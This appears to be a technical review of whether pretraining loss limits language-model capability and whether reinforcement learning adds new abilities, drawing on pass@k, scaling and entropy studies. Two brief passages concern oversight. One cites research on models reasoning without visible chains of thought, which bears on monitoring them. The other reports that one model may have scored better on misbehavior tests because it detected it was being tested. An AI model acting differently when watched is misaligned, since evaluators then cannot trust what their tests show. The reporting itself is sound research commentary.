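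How a test is scored explains some jumps in performance but not others. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this debate, reaches the same conclusion. It describes how training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. An average over many such runs can rise smoothly even though each run jumps.

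### How small gains add up over long tasks

The same multiplication applies to the steps of a task, which is why halving the error per step doubles the length of task a model can complete half the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, extend the calculation to any success rate *s*. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent and never corrected, the longest task it completes at that rate is

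$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point to its score on a single-step benchmark, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. If the work must be right 90% of the time, the gain is still tenfold, but it starts from much shorter tasks.

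Whether this growth can continue as loss nears its floor depends on whether the error per step goes to zero. Suppose a model starts with an error of 1% that falls in proportion to its reducible loss. Compare it with a model that has an extra error of 0.1% per step that better prediction can't remove:

| Reducible loss left | Half-the-time task length, no lasting error | With a lasting error of 0.1% |
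|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 steps | 63 steps |
| 50% | 138 | 115 |
| 25% | 277 | 198 |
| 12.5% | 554 | 308 |
| 0 | No limit | 693 |

A tiny lasting error is therefore enough to bring the ceiling back, unless the model can notice and repair its mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues tested how real models differ from the formula. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Under the formula, that would mean an accuracy of about 95.5% per step, well below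 the model's accuracy on the first step.

Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone accounted for some of the drop. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. They suggest that this comes from training to predict text, because a document with many mistakes is likely to contain more. Larger models completed more turns overall, but errors in their history affected them no less. If the explanation is right, a lower loss may not fix the problem, since a model that predicts text well will also predict more mistakes after a run of them.

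Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect and could take many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of the models tested in 2025, managed more than 2,100. The formula therefore overestimates the performance of models that answer directly and underestimates that of models that can recover from an error. Most of the difference between DeepSeek's two models arose after pretraining, so their base loss would not have predicted it.

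### Tasks done without written reasoning

Loss should predict ability best when a model answers without a chain of thought, which is also how loss is measured. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report for OpenAI that lower base-model perplexity and some changes to the network's design improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

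draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the ability in terms of human working time. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, the estimate is that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks without visible reasoning that would take a person about 25 minutes. The uncertainty runs from 15 to 50 minutes. The relation with perplexity is roughly a straight line, which draganover takes to imply exponential growth in task length, reaching an hour by 2027 if the trend continues. Since the uncertainty alone covers more than a factor of three, the direction of the trend is much firmer than the date.

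### When the text or the test changes

The close fits so far come mostly from averages over many tasks, or from tasks on which the models were already doing reasonably well. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had taken their 17. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

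The 39% figure probably understates the link for larger models. Gadre and colleagues had set aside 29 of the tasks because none of their 154-million-parameter models scored at least ten points above chance on them. Loss can't predict differences in score on a task that is too hard for every model in the comparison.

The choice of text for measuring loss caused a more serious problem. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do much better at the same loss. This is probably because C4 contains very little code, so models trained on it predict code badly, which hardly matters for finishing a story. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text reversed which training collection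 looked better.

Details of the test can matter as much. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose smoothly as loss fell in one group's results but moved up and down in the other's. The two groups had given the models different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. This problem will become more common as leading models' losses converge.

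### Different abilities at the same floor

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied models that had reached the entropy floor. This is possible only with artificial text, whose true probabilities the researchers know. For one set of experiments, they used a random grammar that generates sentences with an entropy of 3.196 nats per token. The models learned to fill in a hidden token instead of predicting the next one, but the floor works the same way.

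The tasks were to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. To test a model, Liu and colleagues left its weights alone and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity:

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm task performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

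The look-up table has the worst results despite having the lowest possible loss. It contains the right probabilities but none of the intermediate structure that an ordinary network builds to calculate them, so the classifier has fewer features to use.

Models also kept improving on tasks after their loss had stopped falling. On two artificial languages, further training added 1.6 and 4.0 percentage points. At nearly the same loss, larger models outperformed smaller ones by 2.0 to 6.9 points.

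Liu and colleagues attribute this to the randomness that makes up the floor. Because the text is unpredictable, each training batch still pushes the weights a little, even when the model's probabilities are already right. They prove that in a network with many ways to reach the floor, these pushes gradually move the weights toward flat regions, where a small change in the weights barely raises the loss. Flatter models did better on the tasks in their experiments. In one comparison, the harmful training left a model more than twice as sharp as ordinary training did, by their measure.

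Two models that assign the same probability to every possible text will also generate the same text, however different they are inside. The internal differences that Liu and colleagues found can therefore matter only when someone trains the model further or uses its internal activity, or when the model is given text unlike its training data. Developers train their base models further, so a model at the floor could still become a better or worse product depending on these differences. But gains of a few points on artificial grammars are weak evidence that the differences could add much ability.

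### A better base model that ends up worse

Longer pretraining can lower a base model's loss but make the model worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found this in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They took versions from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model improved on every task with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard question sets. It was no better than a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

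The researchers traced the problem to growing sensitivity to weight changes. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models and found that it raised the loss more in models with longer pretraining. Further training also changes the weights and can damage what the model has already learned. For example, if longer pretraining lowers the base loss from 3.00 to 2.95 nats, but the loss added by this damage grows from 0.05 to 0.12, the loss after both stages rises from 3.05 to 3.07.

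Smaller weight changes in the later stage do less damage and so delay the problem, but the model also learns less from that stage. Larger models may also avoid it. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 430 for the larger OLMo and 20 for Chinchilla. If the decline depends on that ratio, it would begin in the larger model after roughly 17 trillion tokens. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

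The models that Liu and colleagues studied became less sensitive to changes in their weights with longer training, which seems to conflict with this result. But those models had already reached the floor and had nothing left to learn about the text. Springer's models were still lowering their loss by learning new features, which, in Springer and colleagues' theory, causes the fragility. No real language model is known to have reached the stage that Liu studied.

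### One recipe and many

How far one can trust loss depends mainly on whether the models share their training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models and changed one part of the training recipe at a time. They related each model's loss on general text to its loss on the correct answers to a task:

$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,\big(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}}\big)^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

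*K* and κ are fitted constants, and each *E* is the lowest loss that models trained on a given dataset can reach. Changing the training data moved the whole curve, while changing the tokenizer usually moved it only a little. Model size, context length and training settings had almost no effect on it. Even Mamba, whose architecture is quite different from the usual transformer, stayed close to the same curve when trained on the same data.

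The exponent κ determines how much the task loss falls as the last of the reducible text loss is removed. If κ is 1, each 0.01-nat drop in text loss lowers the task loss by the same amount. If κ is 0.5, removing the last 0.04 nats lowers the task loss as much as the earlier fall from 0.16 to 0.04. If κ is 2, removing the last 0.04 nats lowers it only a fifteenth as much as that earlier fall. In every case the task loss reaches its limit, *E*_task, when the text loss reaches its floor, so within one recipe a text loss close to the floor means that little improvement is left in the task loss.

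Accuracy can still change a lot over that last stretch. Mamba never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, although its loss on the right answers followed the formula throughout. The limits depend on the training data as well as the task. Adding better mathematics texts can lower *E*_task for mathematics even if the loss on ordinary web pages doesn't change.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the same regularity, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence, to choose between network designs by testing models with as few as 4 million parameters. They restrict the method to comparisons in which the data stay fixed, and expect research on better data to need other techniques. Different laboratories rarely use the same data, nor does one laboratory usually keep the same data from year to year. Huang and colleagues still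 found a strong correlation across models from many developers, probably because the models differed widely in loss and had learned from broadly similar web text.

Training after pretraining further weakens the link between loss and task performance. Ivanov found that open models have become more capable over time even at equal base loss, so a limit on a base model's scores at a given loss need not apply to the model that developers build from it.

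## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities that the base model lacked

OpenAI and Anthropic have each built models of very different ability on base models with almost equal loss. Most of the difference must come from what the companies did after pretraining, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. It could have taught the models to solve problems their base models could not solve at all, or made them reliably solve problems the base models solved once in a hundred attempts. If it only improves reliability, the base model still limits what the finished model can do, and a pretraining loss stuck near its floor would eventually limit ability too.

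### Capability scores at equal loss

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, gives figures from the charts that Kaplan published in December:

| Model | Base model's loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
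| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company. All the scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored 12 points below o3. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

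Scores continued to rise at nearly equal loss in 2026, though the gains were smaller. An internal Anthropic model from August with a loss of 0.238 scored 175.8, and Claude Fable 5.2, with a loss of 0.237, scored 179.4.

An index point has no meaning by itself. Epoch AI relates the index to each benchmark through an S-shaped curve. If *C* is a model's capability score, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* the steepness of the curve, the expected result is

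$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, GPT-4o would score 21%, GPT-4.5 43%, o1 56% and o3 71%. According to a page of online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable to Epoch's public ones.

The o1 and o3 models differ from GPT-4o in more than reinforcement learning. Their long chains of thought use far more computation per question, and developers keep improving their example answers, their prompts and the tools they give a model. Kaplan attributes the gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which probably accounts for most of them, since a model has to learn to use a long chain of thought well. But the scores are for whole products, so they don't isolate the effect of any one stage of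 training.

The wider speed-up in 2024 coincides only loosely with the introduction of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speed-up to April, but OpenAI didn't introduce o1 until September.

### Half the pace of progress without a lower loss

Ivanov estimated how fast open models improve at equal loss. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula with two inputs, the base model's loss *L* and the finished model's release date *t* in years:

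$$\text{ECI} = c - aL + bt$$

Here *b* is the yearly gain for models whose base models predict text equally well. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90), and the estimate of *b* is 6.9 index points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year, so *b* is 52% of that gain, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

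About half of the progress therefore came without a lower loss. All 19 models already had reasoning training, so the estimate excludes the initial gain from adding it, which was the largest part of OpenAI's gain at a loss of 0.90.

The half includes more than reinforcement learning. Many open models also learn from text that a stronger model wrote (distillation). Pretraining may have contributed too. If developers added more mathematics to the training data, a later base model could be better at mathematics with the same loss on ordinary web text, and the formula would count this as progress at equal loss. With only nineteen models, it is also hard to separate the effect of loss from that of the date, because loss tends to fall over time. Ivanov found that restricting the analysis to one laboratory's models could move the result more than his other checks, though never outside the error bars.

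He infers that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result holds for the leading closed models. Companies would also respond to such a cap by moving money and researchers into later training, so the past rate could understate what they would achieve.

### What many attempts can reveal

To separate new abilities from better reliability, researchers let a base model and its trained version attempt the same problems many times. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. A benchmark result therefore averages the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, over problems with different success rates *s*. In practice researchers draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* include a correct one:

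$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Suppose a base model solves every problem 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning it solves 80% of the problems every time and the rest never. The last column shows another trained model, which still has a 0.1% chance on each of the remaining problems:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained, no chance on the rest | Trained, 0.1% chance on the rest |
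|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 80% | 81% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% | 85% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 80% | 93% |

Both trained models do far better than the base model with one attempt, but the base model overtakes both before 180 attempts. A crossing like this means training made some problems harder to solve, though it doesn't show whether the solutions disappeared or only became rarer.

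*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but in almost every test the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. The tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six collections of mathematics problems, and other models on programming and on problems with pictures. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

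Other checks supported the view that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of solutions the base model can already produce. On the AIME 2024 contest, a base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. In a test on two problems, with 16 answers to each from a trained model, the base model gave those answers about the same probability as its own most likely ones. Two problems is a small sample, but the result fits the others. In one training run, accuracy with a single attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

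Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms by subtracting each trained model's score with one attempt per problem from the base model's score with 256 attempts. The gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for every algorithm on problems similar to the training set. So even if reinforcement learning could only bring out abilities the base model already has, better methods could raise single-attempt scores by up to about 40 points on such problems without lowering pretraining loss.

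### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model with enough attempts can also find the correct answer by guessing. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 23% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. A language model that rules out most of the wrong numbers would do much better, even if its reasoning were wrong.

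*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. It compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which its developers made from that model by reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each chain of thought several times. When only the answer had to be right, the base model caught up. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is better evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

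They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let *c* be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance after flawed reasoning. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group and divides by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the expected results are

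$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{flawed reasoning: } -\frac{c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If 20% of attempts reason correctly, and correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time (α) while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time (β), the average reward is 0.26 and its standard deviation σ is 0.44. After subtracting the average reward and dividing by σ, correct reasoning gets +1.46 on average and flawed reasoning gets −0.36. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, even though the checker doesn't evaluate the reasoning. If flawed reasoning led to right answers more often than correct reasoning did, training would make flawed reasoning more common.

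The derivation shows how training makes correct reasoning that already occurs more frequent, which Yue and colleagues would accept. In the experiment, the model could produce some correct solutions after training that had been too rare in the base model to appear in 1,024 attempts.

Wen and colleagues' objection is weaker outside mathematics. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests. They also checked some of the rare successes in mathematics by hand. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one correct chain of thought. On AIME, five of six did, with one more case unclear. These samples are small, but Wen and colleagues relied mainly on a model to check the reasoning, and with a thousand attempts per problem, even a rare mistake by that model can make a failed problem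 count as solved.

Under the stricter count, the trained model also did not outperform the base model on every collection. The difference was small on two easier collections, where the base model found correct solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model did no better than the base model. Wen and colleagues suggest this was because the trained model had seen only mathematics problems with whole-number answers in its training, while Minerva contains many physics questions and answers in other forms.

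### Longer training and lost solutions

Another reply is that the early training runs were too short and too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued this in *ProRL* (2025), after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported new patterns of reasoning, especially on tasks the starting model did badly on.

Wu and colleagues, who include Liu, later tested the ProRL models problem by problem, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. They sorted the problems by which version solved them at least once, and did the same for other trained models:

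| Trained model | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 reasoning 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some changes would appear even if researchers tested the same model twice, because a rare success can turn up in one test and not in the other. These chance changes should be gains about as often as losses. With 223 changes for the second ProRL model, chance would rarely make the numbers of gains and losses differ by more than about 30, but they differed by 127. For the Phi-4 model, they differed by only 7 out of 39 changes, which chance could easily explain. The loss of coverage is therefore well established for the small models but much less so for the larger ones.

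Long training added some solutions. On three kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model kept its lead over the starting model through the largest number of attempts tested. On others, the starting model overtook it. In a task that required counting the legs of a group of animals, the ProRL model solved 28% of problems with one attempt, against 4% for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved 40% and the ProRL model 30%.

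ProRL started from a model distilled from R1, a larger model that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning, rather than from a plain base model. The starting model could already reason at length, so the comparison shows what more reinforcement learning adds to such a model, but gives little evidence of how much R1's earlier reinforcement learning had added.

Training on examples from a stronger source expands the range of problems a model can solve more dependably than reinforcement learning does. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same mathematics problems with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised training on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of problems solved in 256 attempts on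 four of six benchmarks, while supervised training maintained or increased it on all six. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 41% of problems with one attempt and 55% with 256, compared with 36% and 67% for the supervised model.

### When reliability becomes a new ability

The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one depends on the length of the task. On a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%. The base model and the trained model both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so by the pass@k test, training had added no new ability.

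Suppose a task contains ten such puzzles and is graded only on the final result. If the puzzles are independent, the trained model completes the task 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). The starting model completes it about 6 times in 10 billion (0.12¹⁰), so it would need around 1.6 billion attempts on average to succeed once. In practice, the trained model has an ability that the starting model lacks, although both can solve each individual puzzle at least some of the time.

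A base model could avoid this problem if someone checked each puzzle separately. Mathematicians with a proof checker and programmers with good tests can sometimes do that. Most work has no checker for the separate steps, and a user who gets 2,048 business plans still has to find the one that is excellent. So although pass@k at large *k* is a good test of what a model contains, it is a poor measure of what people can do with the model.

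### Experiments with skills that researchers control

Real models are trained on so much text that nobody can be sure which solutions were new to them. Lifan Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) by inventing the skills. Each skill was a function that changes a string of letters, with a made-up name that could not have appeared in pretraining. One function might reverse "abc" into "cba", for example. They first taught a model the separate functions. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two then taught it to combine pairs of functions it had not seen combined, and to handle longer chains than any in the training. Training the model to predict correct solutions to the same problems did not produce this result.

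The finding supports a middle position, because the model learned to apply one function to the result of another, even on problems outside its training set, but did not invent the functions themselves. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 of the same functions and also finds that adding reinforcement learning, using a reward only for the final string, greatly improves results across chains of different lengths.

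The original test may have made some chains look harder than they were, since a five-step chain is easier if one step does nothing. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reduced set of 21 functions, after removing some that duplicated others or left most strings unchanged.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with Yuan's. The model had to solve algebra problems made of several small parts, carrying the result of each part into the next. If its earlier supervised training had included two-part examples, reinforcement learning greatly improved its results on problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately.

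The difficulty of the first problems might explain the difference. Suppose a model that has never combined skills carries a result forward correctly 5% of the time. In a group of 16 attempts:

| Parts in the problem | Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 0.01% |

Yuan's model began reinforcement learning on pairs, where it could find successes to learn from, while the algebra model began with three to five parts. If this explanation is right, both results are consistent with reinforcement learning being able to extend a skill from an occasional success, and they differ because of how often each model succeeded at the start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) examines the implied remedy of ordering the problems by difficulty.

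Reinforcement learning on separate skills does not seem to be enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained this way on individual mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill, but in nearly all cases failed on problems that needed two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that training on separate skills may not produce the combined ability, although training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

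*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports more success with combinations in programming. After reinforcement learning on programs that simulate moving objects, a model could combine kinds of simulation that it had rarely been able to combine before. The paper suggests that combining parts of a program is easier than finding the new line of reasoning that a combined mathematics problem may require. But success stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution, such as finding the special conditions under which an object repeats its path forever. OMEGA reports the same for mathematics problems that need a new strategy.

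These experiments show that reinforcement learning is weakest on problems where there are no partial successes to build on. But they used fairly brief training and models much smaller than the leading ones, so they don't show that reinforcement learning in general can't find new strategies.

Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue controlled the earlier stages as well, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved in 128 attempts only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the reinforcement learning problems were at the edge of the model's ability. To carry a skill over to a new setting, the model needed at least a little exposure to that setting in pretraining. These results help reconcile the studies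 of real models, because a test can't reveal much expansion if the base model already solves the problems within a few attempts or if they are far too hard.

### Ceilings within reinforcement learning

Even if pretraining loss doesn't limit reinforcement learning directly, the training could run into limits of its own. Ganqu Cui and colleagues identified one in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They measured the entropy of the model's own output, meaning how uncertain it is about each token it writes. This is a different quantity from the entropy floor of human text. As training raised the score *R*, the output entropy *H* fell, and the two followed

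$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with constants *a* and *b* that depend on the model and the data. For the made-up values *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8:

| Output entropy in nats | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 58% |
| 0 | 60% |

When the entropy reaches zero, the score stops at *b* − *a*, because a model with no uncertainty gives the same answer every time. All the attempts in a group then earn the same reward, which leaves no differences in reward to train on. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, most of the entropy disappeared early in training, and most of the gain in score came at the same time.

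Cui's formula describes training that does nothing to preserve entropy. Wu and colleagues found a different pattern in models whose developers had taken steps to keep them exploring. ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% while its entropy per token increased from 0.44 to 0.52. But the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so the model varied its wording and intermediate steps more while reaching the same answer more often. Developers can therefore avoid the formula's ceiling, at least for a time, but higher token entropy doesn't guarantee that a model will produce different solutions.

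Low entropy only partly explains why trained models lose coverage. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better with many attempts.

Devvrit Khatri and colleagues measured a ceiling more directly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They related the score on held-out problems to the computation *C* used in reinforcement learning with an S-shaped curve:

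$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R*₀ is the score before training, *A* the upper limit, *C*_mid the computation that achieves half of the possible gain, and *B* the steepness. If a model starts at 20%, has a limit of 60% and *B* is 1:

| Computation relative to *C*_mid | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 100 | 59.6% |

The last tenfold increase adds less than 4 points. On this curve, reinforcement learning flattens out much as pretraining loss does.

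But *A*, like the fitted constant in a pretraining scaling law, depends on the training setup. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the training recipe changed the upper limit, while many others, including the order of the problems and the way the method normalizes rewards, mainly changed how fast a model approached it. Each limit also applies to one starting model and one kind of problem. A developer who improves the recipe, starts with a better base model or adds new tasks gets a new curve. An extrapolated limit can also be wrong for the same reasons as an extrapolated floor.

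### Reinforcement learning inside pretraining

The stages may not stay separate. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a cap on pretraining could lead laboratories to move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. Researchers have also tried the reverse. In *RLP* (2025), a group at NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to ordinary pretraining text. The model writes a short chain of thought *z* before predicting the next token *x*, and its reward is how much the thought helped:

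$$r = \ln \pi(x\mid \text{context}, z) - \ln \pi(x\mid \text{context})$$

If the thought raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 40%, the reward is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The text supplies the answer, so the method needs no separate checker and can use any document, not only problems with known solutions.

The entropy floor still applies because the model generates its thought before it receives the next token, so the thought can't contain information about the token beyond what the context provides. Even a perfect thought can't bring the average loss below the entropy. The average reward therefore can't exceed the model's reducible loss, which is its loss without thinking minus the entropy. For the 700-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla table, that limit would be 0.12 nats per token.

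The bound applies to the reward, so a small bound does not rule out a large gain in ability. Thinking before it predicts gives the model more computation, which could help it find patterns that look like noise to a model answering at once, as in the experiments by Finzi and colleagues. The model also learns to reason about many more subjects than mathematics and code. The NVIDIA group reported large gains on mathematics and science benchmarks that remained after further training, though it tested only models with at most 12 billion parameters.

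### What a stronger base model still contributes

Pretraining's clearest contribution is a base model capable enough for reinforcement learning to work. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its very large V3 base model and got the reasoning model R1-Zero. The same approach did not work well on a base model with 32 billion parameters, although that model improved a great deal when DeepSeek distilled R1 into it. Wen and colleagues use their derivation to explain the difference. A weaker model reasons correctly less often, and its correct reasoning leads to right answers less reliably, so training has less to reinforce. Wu and colleagues give the extreme example of GPT-2, in which they doubt reinforcement learning could bring out advanced reasoning.

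A stronger base model also helps with tasks that reinforcement learning doesn't cover. DAPO-Qwen-32B got much better at contest mathematics but no better at Minerva's science questions, which fits Ord's idea that reinforcement learning adds depth without breadth. In Ivanov's data, about half of the open models' progress came with lower base-model loss.

Training may carry over better to new situations when the base model is stronger. Kaplan compared misbehavior scores from automated tests of four Claude models that had gone through the same round of later training. Lower scores are better, and they fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

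Reinforcement learning does produce abilities that the base model lacked in practice, by combining skills and making performance on long tasks reliable, but mainly where the base model already had the component skills and occasionally succeeded. If pretraining loss stopped falling, developers could still improve models a lot through reinforcement learning, judging by the 40-point gap between success rates with one attempt and with 256, but they would have fewer new component skills to build on.

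Developers could replenish that supply without making models better at predicting human writing. A trained model that finds a rare solution can write it out thousands of times, and the next base model can learn it from that text as easily as from a textbook. Kaplan lists such synthetic data among the main uses of Anthropic's computing power. The limit set by the base model would then move with each generation, while the loss on a fixed set of older human text might hardly change.
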